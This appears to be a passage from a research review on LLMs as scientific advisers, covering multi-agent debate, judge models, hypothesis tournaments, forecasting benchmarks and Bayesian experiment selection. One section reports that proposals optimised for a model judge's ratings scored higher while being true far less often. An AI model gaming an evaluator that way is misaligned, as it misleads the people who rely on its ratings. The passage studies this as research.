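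Models do not reliably pool facts that are divided among them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tests this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which no agent can find the right option from its own facts, though a single model that has all the facts can. People are also bad at this, because they spend most of a discussion on what everyone already knows, and *Consilience* (2026) says that groups of models repeat many of the failures of human groups. A laboratory that holds all the documents can avoid the problem by having each model list the important facts from its share and then giving every model the combined list.

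Adding a judge is another way to make discussion useful. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a third party decides between them. Researchers first proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that have more knowledge than they do. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a 2024 experiment by Anthropic in which the debaters had read a science fiction story and the judge had not. With debaters trained to be persuasive, model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% without a debate. The debate helped because the debaters could pass on what the story said. Models debating rival hypotheses have not seen the true explanation, so they can only bring out facts and arguments that bear on it.

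The judge's ability also matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 work through their disagreements step by step instead of arguing against each other. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but worsened those of two stronger judges by about 3%. The conflict itself apparently gave the stronger judges useful information.

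The judged debates most relevant to scientific questions are those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries. The result in the title comes from five experiments with 507 people as judges and more than 40 experiments with models as judges. The paper recorded what judges believed beforehand, because a judge who already knew the answer would also be right after the debate. The result is a reason to have the researcher, rather than a weaker model, listen to the panel and decide.

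Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, had Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B debate for five rounds, with and without a judge. In cases where the debaters disagreed and at least one was right, they counted how often the group failed to end with the correct answer. For two debaters on common-sense questions, the failure rate was 80% to 86% without a judge and 36% to 41% with one. This comparison somewhat overstates the judge's benefit, because a pair that kept disagreeing without a judge counted as a failure, whereas the judge had to choose. Picking one of the two original answers at random would have failed half the time. On MMLU-Pro, however, the judge raised the mixed pair's accuracy from 65.8% to 72.3%, about six points better than the stronger model alone.

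Finally, discussion helps when an answer is easier to check than to find, as in the gems problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this with code and visual puzzles, where the judge sees the task and the proposed answer, and a critic helps look for faults. A judge can check parts of a scientific proposal in the same way, such as its units, its arithmetic, whether a cited paper exists, or whether a control is missing. The judge can't check the cause of the low conductivity this way, so a debate can improve the design of the experiment more easily than it can replace the experiment.

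### Safeguards

Having every model answer privately before any discussion is the easiest safeguard and probably the most valuable. It preserves the first vote, which in Choi and colleagues' tests was about as good as any later one. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) also asks for a private answer after the discussion in most of its studies, and tells each model that it may keep its old answer, adopt the group's or give another. The researcher can then see which models changed their answers, and in which direction.

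Some evidence supports hiding who wrote each answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who also wrote *Debate or Vote*, tested this in *When Identity Skews Debate*. They removed the labels that told a model which answer was its own and which came from a peer, so that the labels could not lead it to favour either one. They found that models deferred to peers far more often than they clung to their own answers. But a model may still recognise its own style, as the results on self-preference suggest, and most of the anonymous answers can still disagree with its own.

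Assigning a dissenter has a smaller effect than its popularity suggests. Yao and colleagues gave each debater one of eight levels of agreeableness, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Groups of only peacemakers tended to do worst. For the Qwen and Llama pair on common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% across the combinations, and was 81.0% without these instructions. The best of 81 combinations gained about one point, measured on the same questions used to select it. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which moderately strong instructions to disagree worked better than an order to disagree on every point. A model that must object will also object to true claims, so its dissent is not evidence against a hypothesis and is useful only if it includes something one can check.

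Dissent that models offer unprompted deserves to be taken more seriously. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) states its finding in its title. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic debated questions from six benchmarks. The majority was right on 74.3% of the questions, and on another 10.0% a lone dissenter was right but was outvoted. A laboratory that records the outvoted explanation can still test it.

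Asking models to give a reason whenever they change an answer doesn't prevent bad changes. Wynn and colleagues' prompts told the models to explain their reasoning, and the models abandoned correct answers anyway. Promising a "payoff" for correct answers didn't help either, and in many cases the number of harmful changes rose. Reasons are still useful to the researcher when they name a fact that can be looked up, such as "The impedance data separate the grains from the contacts", rather than only expressing agreement, such as "I find the majority's reasoning convincing".

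Any safeguard that makes models more stubborn may also make them less willing to accept a valid correction. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how often models kept a correct answer against a unanimous wrong group, and how often they accepted a correct answer from the group after making a mistake. As its title indicates, the known remedies improve one and worsen the other. Keeping the models' private answers avoids this trade-off, because the researcher can let the models change their minds freely without losing the original disagreement.

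## Forecasting studies: ranking hypotheses before a test

A laboratory can usually test only a few of its proposals, so it has to decide which to test first. Suppose it has 30 proposals, six of which would work, and money for five experiments. Choosing five at random would find one working proposal on average. A method that ranks a working proposal above a failing one 64% of the time would put fewer than two working proposals in its top five on average, and one that does so 91% of the time would put between three and four there. The last two figures assume that the scores of working and failing proposals follow bell curves of equal width. Language models have reached both percentages, on different tasks, and have done no better than chance on others.

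The best way to evaluate a ranking is to compare it with later test results. Many studies compare it with expert opinions instead, because these are easier to collect.

### Tournaments and the Elo rule

The simplest way to rank proposals is to have a judge model score each one, but the scores tend to bunch together. In HypoArena, the tournament from *Before the Action*, most of the competing models' scores fell within about one point of each other when the judge used a fixed list of criteria. When the judge compared hypotheses in pairs, the models' ratings spread over hundreds of points.

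Co-Scientist's ratings come from what Google DeepMind calls an "idea tournament" and follow the Elo rule, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If proposals A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the rule gives the probability that A wins as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A and B have equal ratings, A's predicted chance of winning, P, is 50%. If A leads by 200 points, P is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. After each comparison, the program adds K × (result − P) to A's rating, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the step size. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. With K = 32, a proposal that leads by 200 points gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't. After many comparisons, the ratings roughly reproduce how often the judge prefers one proposal to another.

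The 76% is therefore a forecast of the judge's choices, not the probability that A is true. If the judge tends to choose long proposals with a detailed mechanism, these will get high ratings whether or not they are correct. In a panel's tournament, self-preference can also raise the ratings of the judging model's own proposals. A tournament will also rank a proposal first even if all 30 are false.

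### Ratings compared with opinions and results

For *Before the Action*, human experts and the main model judge each evaluated 1,500 pairs of hypotheses, and the study compared the two resulting rankings of the competing models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90, meaning that the two rankings agreed on the order of about 95% of pairs of models. It was 0.97 for financial analysis but only 0.53 for biomedical science, where the rankings agreed on about three pairs in four. A model's rank averages over many hypotheses, so agreement on which of two particular hypotheses is better can be much weaker, as Bao and colleagues found when they compared model judges with scientists. *Before the Action* also compared the models' hypotheses with those taken from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The papers' hypotheses did better when the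 conference had accepted the paper. This links the ratings to reviewers' opinions, which can also be wrong.

Gottweis and colleagues found that Co-Scientist's higher-rated answers to graduate-level science questions were more often right. But those questions had known answers, and the team tested only top-ranked proposals in the laboratory, so its results cannot show whether higher-ranked proposals work more often than lower-ranked ones.

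Rankings are easy to check against results in machine learning, where experiments are cheap and plentiful. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. Off-the-shelf models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers. This suggests that asking a general-purpose model to judge ideas isn't enough to get good forecasts. A system built for the task was right on 29 of 45 difficult pairs (64.4%) and clearly beat a group of 25 specialists, but with so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* trains models on a much larger set of 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards. Both studies based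 the correct answers on measured results rather than personal judgment.

### Checking claims against complete tables

The most thorough comparison of rankings with the truth is *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*. It uses two public tables of machine-learning results. NAS-Bench-201 covers small image-recognition networks with six connections, each with one of five operations, and HPOBench covers 30,000 settings of another type of network. Other researchers had already trained every variant, so a program could immediately check any claim of the right form.

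Each claim specifies a change, a condition and a direction, for example that a certain operation on one connection helps less when another connection is missing. NAS-Bench-201 has 1,740 possible claims. A claim counts as true if the difference is in the stated direction and at least two percentage points on all three image collections. Only 198 claims meet this standard, so random guesses would be right 11% of the time. The researchers pre-registered the study, writing down their criteria before running each stage.

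Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each proposed claims alone. A panel of other models then gave a probability to every possible claim, without knowing which ones had been proposed. For Sonnet's claims, the main panel was Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the proposer and the panel came from the same developer. The researchers corrected the panel's probabilities against the table, then compared the number of true claims with the number implied by the corrected probabilities.

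When Sonnet listed ten claims for NAS-Bench-201 directly, 79% were true. In a two-step procedure, Sonnet drafted 30 claims and was then asked, in a separate call, to keep ten that it thought at least 55% likely but that other models would put below 50%. Of these, 83% were true. The small rise in accuracy matters less than the drop in the panel's expectations. The panel expected about 68% of the directly listed claims to be true, but only about 54% of the selected ones. When Sonnet instead kept the ten claims it thought most likely, 82% were true, but the panel had expected about 73%. A laboratory would waste about equally few tests with either selection rule, but the first would confirm more claims that the other models had doubted.

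It is unclear why the first rule worked. Sonnet apparently did not follow the instructions, because in a separate rating it gave 55% or higher to only 27% of the kept claims, compared with 45% of the rejected ones. The gain also depended on a few recurring claims. Without the ten most influential ones, it disappeared against two of the three comparison sets and shrank to a quarter of its size against the third. The largest contribution came from a claim that Sonnet often made when listing claims directly but avoided when using the two-step procedure. The corrected panel gave this claim a probability of 97%, but it was false because it missed the two-point threshold on one image collection by 0.07 points. The researchers confirmed the gain only for Sonnet on one table. When they applied the same rule to GPT's claims, it helped on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench.

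The models' probabilities are more directly useful for ranking hypotheses. On NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 91% of the time, Opus 88%, Sonnet 71% and Haiku 67%. These figures cover all 1,740 claims, many of which were presumably easy to dismiss. Among the claims that Sonnet had drafted itself, it rated a true claim above a false one only 51% of the time, no better than chance. A laboratory that asks a model to rank a shortlist the model wrote is relying on this second kind of comparison.

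### When proposals are optimised for the judge

The same study measured the effect of optimising proposals for a model judge's ratings. Over three rounds, a copy of Opus rewrote the instructions for generating claims, favouring versions whose claims the judge, also Opus, rated higher for novelty and quality. The researchers then used the resulting instructions with all three generators.

| Table | Generator | True, direct | True, optimised | Judge's score (of 20), direct | Judge's score, optimised |
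|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet | 79% | 43% | Not scored | Not scored |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench | Sonnet | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| HPOBench | Opus | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| HPOBench | GPT | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

The judge's scores rose in every case where the researchers had them, while the share of true claims fell by roughly half to two thirds. This was partly because the optimised instructions banned two types of claim that experts would find obvious, and those types were most often true. But on HPOBench the claims were also true less often than direct claims of the same type (35% to 43%, compared with 80% to 96%).

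A second judge from another developer would have given some warning. GPT-6 Astra also found the optimised claims more novel, but it rated their quality lower in all six cases, so its total score hardly changed. A laboratory should therefore look at the two ratings separately, since a high novelty rating can hide a low quality rating in the total. The study tested only one set of optimised instructions, so the size of the loss may be unusual. But Co-Scientist also rewrites its highly rated hypotheses and enters them in the tournament again, so it could face the same problem.

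### Token probabilities instead of a verdict

A model can also rank hypotheses without giving an opinion on any of them, through the probabilities it gives to each fragment, or token, of a text. A text that it finds predictable gets high probabilities throughout. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, used this to score hypotheses. The model reads the background and the research question, followed by one hypothesis, and the score is

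S = −(1/n) Σ ln p_t

where n is the number of tokens in the hypothesis and p_t is the probability of token t given everything before it. The hypothesis with the lowest score, which surprises the model least, comes first. The researchers also tried a variant that uses the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

Rajwal and colleagues took 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines and mixed each paper's hypothesis with 15 incorrect alternatives. Seven freely available models with one to twenty billion parameters scored the candidates independently. On average, they ranked the published hypothesis first for 33% of the papers, compared with 6% by chance. GPT-5, when asked for its top five, ranked it first for only 16.6%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the best single result, 53.1%, with the raw outputs. But the researchers chose that result afterwards from 14 combinations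 of model and method, and they warn against treating it as a fair estimate.

One of the comparisons is unfair to GPT-5. In pairs, the seven models' token probabilities favoured the published hypothesis over an alternative 69% to 74% of the time, while GPT-5's apparent rate was only 37.4%, worse than guessing. GPT-5 had ranked only five of the 16 hypotheses, and the scoring put the published hypothesis last if it was not among them. Treating the 11 unranked hypotheses as tied raises GPT-5's rate to about 57%. That is still lower than the other models' rates, but poor scientific judgement may not be the only reason. In earth science, GPT-5's top five included the published hypothesis for 18.5% of the papers, while five random picks would have included it 31% of the time. The study used only one prompt, and a different one might have produced a better result.

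The token method has its own weakness because it measures how expected a text is. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that specialists wrote the published hypotheses, which may read better than the alternatives. A true hypothesis can also be one that few people would write. For example, "The grain boundaries make no difference to the conductivity" might score badly because papers seldom propose null hypotheses. The study also tested whether models could recognise the hypothesis a paper had pursued, not whether that hypothesis was right.

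In materials science and physics, the token method did no better than GPT-5, so the laboratory with the faulty ceramic has little reason to prefer it. If the laboratory tries the method anyway, it could reword each hypothesis several times and discard any ranking that changes with the wording. It would also need a model that provides access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not.

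### BrainBench and its successors

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) popularized the use of a model's surprise as a forecast. It presented BrainBench, a neuroscience test in which each question pairs an original abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version that has changed results but the same background and methods. Human experts picked the original 63.4% of the time. Each model was tested alone, and the version it found less surprising counted as its choice. The models averaged about 81%, and further training on neuroscience papers improved on that.

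Later experiments make the result look less like scientific reasoning. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 design, only on neuroscience text. It scored 63%, about the same as the experts. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on text in reverse order, and they did as well as models trained the normal way. A model trained only on reversed text is unlikely to work out a result from a description of the methods. It seems more likely that neuroscience papers contain many regularities linking methods to findings, which even a small model can learn. Forecasts based on such regularities can still be useful, but they would probably fail when an experiment gives an unusual result.

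*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor with recent models. Specialists turned physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025 into 405 questions, each describing an experiment and asking for its outcome. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required a number or a description. The 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. These figures are much lower than BrainBench's mainly because the task is harder. Random guessing picks the right one of two abstracts half the time but rarely produces the right number.

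Background facts chosen by specialists raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points. Background that the models wrote themselves often lowered accuracy by introducing false assumptions and irrelevant details. So a laboratory that wants a forecast should supply the relevant facts itself. Even then, most of the forecasts will probably be wrong if its problem resembles these questions.

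### 719 hypotheses from business journals

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), which received news coverage in 2026, reported a seemingly higher success rate. The researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management papers was true or false. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, and GPT-5 mini, a small version of GPT-5, was right 80% of the time in 2025. Given the models used, the results are weak evidence about how well the strongest models would do.

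GPT-5 mini's 80% accuracy is misleading because the papers had confirmed most of the hypotheses. Among those they had not confirmed, the model correctly answered "false" only 16.4% of the time. Together, these figures imply that at least 76% of the hypotheses were confirmed, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least that much, and possibly more than GPT-5 mini. Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% for guessing and get 60%, but their adjustment assumes that half the hypotheses were true. With the real proportions, Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, would be at most about 0.23, where 1 is perfect.

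A laboratory's tests are most useful for finding out which proposals fail, and a model that calls nearly everything true cannot help with that. An "unconfirmed" proposal may still be true, however, because the study may have been too small to detect a real effect.

Repeating the question helped only slightly. GPT-5 mini answered 72.9% of the hypotheses correctly all ten times and 13.9% incorrectly all ten times, so 16% of its unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 20% overall.

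### Calibration

An adviser is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance come true. Suppose a model gives 20 proposals a 90% chance of working and another 20 a 60% chance. The laboratory tests all 40, and 14 of the first group (70%) and eight of the second (40%) work. The model ranked the two groups correctly, but its probabilities were 20 points too high. The laboratory can correct for this by reading "90%" as 70% next time. Suppose a second model gives every proposal a 55% chance. Since 22 of the 40 worked, it is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding what to test first. Ranking depends only on the order of the probabilities, though their size matters once the laboratory wants to combine them with a test result.

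*SciPredict* tested whether forecasters can identify which of their predictions to trust. Sehwag and colleagues asked human experts and models to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts were no more accurate overall, but a laboratory could have used their ratings, unlike the models', to decide which experiments it could safely skip.

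Models' internal probabilities may be more informative than their stated confidence. On BrainBench, Luo and colleagues found that models were more often right when they assigned one version of an abstract a much higher probability than the other. Stated probabilities can also be informative, as GPT-6 Astra's ranked the claims about NAS-Bench-201 well. However, it is a newer model than those in *SciPredict*, and the subject was narrow and well documented. A laboratory can't assume that either result will hold in its own field.

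The way a laboratory asks for a probability can also distort the answer. At first, *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses* asked the panel only how likely a change was to have a higher effect under the stated condition. It counted the remaining probability as a lower effect, although that remainder included the possibility of no real difference. This made it seem that Claude proposed more claims that were both true and surprising to the panel after reading some experimental results, and three pre-registered stages appeared to confirm it. Yet on NAS-Bench-201 the share of true claims had fallen, from 79% to 45% for Sonnet and from 87% to 75% for Opus. When the researchers offered all three outcomes, the Claude models gave "no consistent, meaningful difference" an average of 47% to 70%, and Claude's apparent gain disappeared. Because models seldom propose a null hypothesis, but these gave it substantial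 probability when asked, the battery laboratory should ask for probabilities on "no effect" and "some other cause" alongside the causes it names.

### When the future is already in the training data

Most of these studies have models "predict" the results of experiments that are already finished, so a model may be repeating a result from its training data. Researchers call this problem leakage.

The studies differ in how well they guard against memorized results. Cicek and colleagues used freely available papers published since 2021, so many of them may have been in GPT-5 mini's training data. If they were, the model apparently retained the hypotheses better than the record of which ones failed. The tables behind NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench have been public for years, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that the models have partly memorized them. In Rajwal and colleagues' study, the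 Llama models did best although their training data ended in December 2023, before the papers appeared, and models with later data did worse. Memorization would produce the opposite pattern, though this result does not rule it out in the other models.

*SciPredict* has the clearest safeguard, since its questions come only from papers published after the training cutoff the researchers report for the models. Some results may still have been in the training data, because scientists often present findings at conferences or post an early version before the paper comes out. The training data of later models may also include the papers themselves, so a newer model's higher score might reflect either better forecasting or recall of the published results.

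A laboratory can ensure that a model has not had access to the results by recording its forecasts before running the experiments. Twenty or thirty forecasts would give only a rough idea of the model's accuracy, but they would concern the laboratory's own field and methods.

### What to test first, and what to believe

It is reasonable to test hypotheses in ranked order if the ranking method has beaten chance on similar problems and the laboratory keeps the lower-ranked proposals. A mistaken ranking then wastes some time and money but does not permanently exclude the right explanation. A much quicker or cheaper test should sometimes go first despite a low ranking. If checking the electrode contacts on the ceramic takes an afternoon and growing a single crystal takes two months, it makes sense to check the contacts first even if every model ranks a contact problem last.

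The laboratory should also use some of its tests to check the ranking itself. In each round of five tests, it might take four proposals from the top of the list and draw the fifth at random from the rest. One random draw proves very little, but after ten rounds the laboratory would have 40 results for highly ranked proposals and ten for the others. If the two groups succeed equally often, the ranking is probably of little use.

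The laboratory should not accept a hypothesis because it ranks first, since the ranking contains no new observation of the ceramic. Suppose a model proposes the grain-boundary hypothesis, gives it a high probability and then picks it in a tournament. All three steps draw on the same training data and the same background note, so they are not three pieces of evidence. A calibrated forecast can serve as the starting probability, but only a measurement, such as the conductivity of a single crystal, can show whether the hypothesis is right.

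## Theory: choosing a decisive experiment and updating on its result

How far a measurement should shift belief depends on how probable its result was under each rival hypothesis. In an invented example, three different models have each supported a different explanation of the ceramic's low conductivity. Before any test, the laboratory assigns prior probabilities of 0.5 to the grain boundaries, 0.3 to the electrode contacts and 0.2 to a wrong assumption in the simulation. It assumes for now that one of the three is the main cause.

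The laboratory is considering two experiments. In experiment A, it fires a new sample for longer, which makes the grains larger and leaves fewer boundaries for the ions to cross. The result is positive if the conductivity clearly rises. But longer firing also makes the ceramic denser and its surface smoother, so the conductivity will probably rise whatever the main cause is. The probability of a positive result is 0.9 if the main cause is the grain boundaries, 0.8 if it is the contacts and 0.7 if it is the simulation. In experiment B, the laboratory grows a single crystal, and the result is positive if the crystal conducts about as well as the simulation predicted. The probabilities for the same three causes are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1.

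### Bayes' rule and the Bayes factor

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once a result r is known, called its posterior:

P(H | r) = P(H) × P(r | H) / P(r)

P(r | H) is the probability of the result if H is true. P(r), the overall probability of the result, is the sum of P(H) × P(r | H) over all the hypotheses. If B is negative, the three products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. They add up to 0.47, and dividing each by 0.47 gives posteriors of 0.11, 0.51 and 0.38.

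| | Probability of this result | Grain boundaries | Contacts | Simulation | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| A positive | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 1.43 |
| A negative | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| B positive | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| B negative | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 1.37 |

The Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the result under one by its probability under the other. A negative B has a probability of 0.8 under the contact hypothesis and 0.1 under the grain-boundary hypothesis, so the factor is 8 in favour of the contact hypothesis. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.6 (0.3/0.5) by 8 gives posterior odds of 4.8. Because the factor does not depend on the priors, two researchers who give the grain-boundary hypothesis different priors can still agree on how strong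 the new evidence is, provided they accept the same predictions.

Under the grain-boundary hypothesis, both experiments have a 0.9 chance of a positive result. A positive result from A raises the hypothesis's probability only from 0.50 to 0.54, while one from B raises it to 0.85. The difference comes entirely from the rival hypotheses, which also predict a positive result from A. Even five positive results in a row from A would raise the probability only to 0.69, assuming the repeats are independent once the true cause is fixed. A researcher who looked only at what the grain-boundary hypothesis predicts would think the two experiments were equally good tests of it.

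### Expected information gain

The laboratory needs to compare experiments before it knows their results. It can measure its uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the hypotheses. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The priors have an entropy of 1.485 bits. The expected information gain is this figure minus the average entropy after the experiment, with each possible result weighted by its probability:

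EIG = H(prior) − Σ P(r) × H(posterior after r)

Experiment A leaves an average of 1.455 bits of entropy, a gain of 0.03 bits. Experiment B leaves 1.033 bits, a gain of 0.45. B is about 15 times as informative, and matching it would take at least 15 repeats of A.

A single result can also increase the uncertainty. A negative result from A would leave the three hypotheses almost equally probable, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. A negative result from B would lower the entropy by only 0.12 bits, even though it would overturn the laboratory's ranking of the hypotheses, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, not how far they have moved. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that one can instead measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, and that averaging it over the possible results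 gives the same expected gain. By that measure, the laboratory would learn more from a negative result from B (0.51 bits) than from a positive one (0.40 bits).

Two experiments with equally confident predictions can thus have very different values. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) shows that any reasonable measure of information amounts to measuring how much the likelihood ratios (here, the Bayes factors) vary across the possible results. The Bayes factor for the grain boundaries against the contacts is either 1.1 or 0.5 in experiment A, and either 4.5 or 0.125 in experiment B.

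A spreadsheet is enough for the calculation when there are only a few hypotheses and the results are yes or no. The calculation is much harder when the result is a continuous measurement and the hypotheses contain unknown quantities, because the computer has to estimate the overall probability of each simulated result separately. Rainforth and colleagues describe recent methods that make this feasible. They also warn that the answer is only as good as the assumed predictions, and that a rule of thumb may work better when nobody can build an accurate model. The weak point in the ceramic example is that 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 may not be sensible numbers.

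### Choosing the next experiment

The use of entropy for this purpose goes back to the statistician Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He took the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, turned the idea into a routine for comparing several possible mechanisms for one process. After each experiment, the researcher calculates which conditions for the next one would best discriminate between the mechanisms.

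The ceramic example shows why expected gains must be recalculated after each result. Suppose the laboratory could also run experiment C, replacing the electrode contacts to see whether the conductivity rises. The probability of a rise is 0.8 if the contacts are the problem and 0.1 otherwise. At the start, C has an expected gain of 0.35 bits, less than B's 0.45. After a negative result from B, the contacts and the simulation are the two leading explanations. Repeating B now has an expected gain of only 0.19 bits, compared with 0.40 for C.

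Computers were slow in 1967, so Box and Hill did not calculate the expected gain itself. They used an upper bound on it, as Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) explain in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*. The bound adds up how much the predictions of each pair of hypotheses differ, weighted by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. For the ceramic, it is 0.06 bits for A and 1.06 for B. A yes-or-no result can't provide more than one bit, so 1.06 can't be the actual gain, but the bound still ranks A and B in the right order. A more serious weakness, which Meeter and colleagues point out, is that the bound can favour an experiment about a hypothesis that earlier data have almost ruled out, if its prediction is extreme enough.

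They compared it with the statistician Herman Chernoff's rule of treating the current favourite hypothesis as true and choosing the experiment that best separates it from its closest rivals. This works well in the long run, but the favourite may be wrong early on, which could waste the first experiments. If a panel favours a hypothesis because of a shared blind spot, Chernoff's rule would start by treating that mistaken hypothesis as true.

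Meeter and colleagues also measured how much choosing the experiment helps. They simulated a search for one biased coin, which landed heads 45% of the time, among fair coins. Here both rules lead to tossing whichever coin currently looks most likely to be the biased one. With three coins, the search took 1,518 tosses on average, compared with 2,695 when the program picked coins at random. With 12 coins, it took 6,060 instead of 24,206. Choosing well therefore saved more when there were more hypotheses, which is encouraging for a laboratory with a long list from a panel. But the program was given the exact probabilities, which a laboratory has to guess.

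Many scientific hypotheses also contain adjustable numbers, which allow a wrong hypothesis to fit the data after some tuning. Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion for this problem in 1975, known as T-optimality. In the form that Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination*, give, one hypothesis predicts the value η₀(x) under conditions x, and its rival predicts η₁(θ, x), where θ stands for the rival's adjustable numbers. The researcher chooses the set of conditions that makes

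T = min over θ of the average of (η₀(x) − η₁(θ, x))²

as large as possible. In words, the researcher looks for conditions under which the rival still misses badly after the most favourable tuning. Suppose one hypothesis says that conductivity follows a particular curve as the temperature rises, and the other says that it follows some straight line. Measurements at two temperatures are useless, however precise, because a straight line can pass through any two points. A third measurement between them can expose the difference.

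T-optimality requires the researcher to assume that one of the two hypotheses is true, even though the experiment is meant to find out which one is. Assuming the other hypothesis instead can lead to a different experiment. Expected information gain treats all the hypotheses alike, but the researcher has to supply priors for the hypotheses and their parameters.

### What an experiment is worth

These expected gains don't account for the time or money each experiment requires. If C takes an afternoon and B takes two months, C should come first, even though B is expected to yield 0.1 bits more. Dividing each expected gain by the time or money required gives a rough order of priority. A is rarely worth running, because the laboratory would have to repeat it many times to learn as much as it could from running B or C once.

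The cost of an observation, c, also affects when to stop. Chernoff's rule, as Meeter and colleagues describe it, ends the search when the likelihood ratio of the leading hypothesis to its nearest rival exceeds 1/c, so a lower cost means more evidence is required. In the coin simulations c was 1/99, so the search continued until the leading hypothesis made the data more than 99 times as probable as the runner-up did.

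Information can also be useless in practice. For instance, if the laboratory would rebuild the simulation anyway, an experiment that only measures how wrong the simulation is would not change its plans. Lindley deliberately left such considerations out. A laboratory that wants a working battery by spring should skip an experiment if no possible result would change what it does next.

### When every hypothesis on the list is false

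Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the listed hypotheses, so their probabilities always add up to 1, even if none of them is right. Suppose B and C are both negative. The probabilities are then 0.18 for the grain boundaries, 0.19 for the contacts and 0.64 for the simulation. The simulation is now the most probable explanation because the other two became less likely, although no experiment has examined it directly. An unwanted second compound, which the laboratory left off its list, has a probability of zero.

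The obvious fix is to add "some other cause" with a prior of, say, 0.1 and shrink the other priors in proportion, but it is hard to decide what an unspecified cause predicts. If the laboratory assumes that such a cause would produce a positive result in each experiment with probability 0.1, the two negative results raise the probability of "some other cause" to 0.26. If the laboratory assumes 0.5 instead, that probability stays at about 0.10. The data cannot show which assumption is better. The entry is still worth including because it stops the listed hypotheses from reaching certainty too easily, but its posterior is a rough guide at best.

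A better warning sign is a result that none of the listed hypotheses predicted at all well. If the single crystal conducted five times better than the simulation predicted, that result would have been very improbable under all three hypotheses. Bayes' rule would still rank one of them highest, but the sensible response would be to look for another explanation. Statisticians therefore distinguish a hypothesis's probability relative to its rivals from its adequacy, meaning how well it fits the data by itself. *Discrimination and Criticism of Single-Response Models* (Henson, Box and Stewart, 1996) provides formulas for both.

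Language models can help here by suggesting additions to the list. The system in Murphy (2026), *Model Discovery Agent*, uses a language model only for this purpose. It fits and weighs the candidate explanations with ordinary statistics, and uses the language model to generate new ones only when the best candidate predicts badly.

### Trust in an adviser

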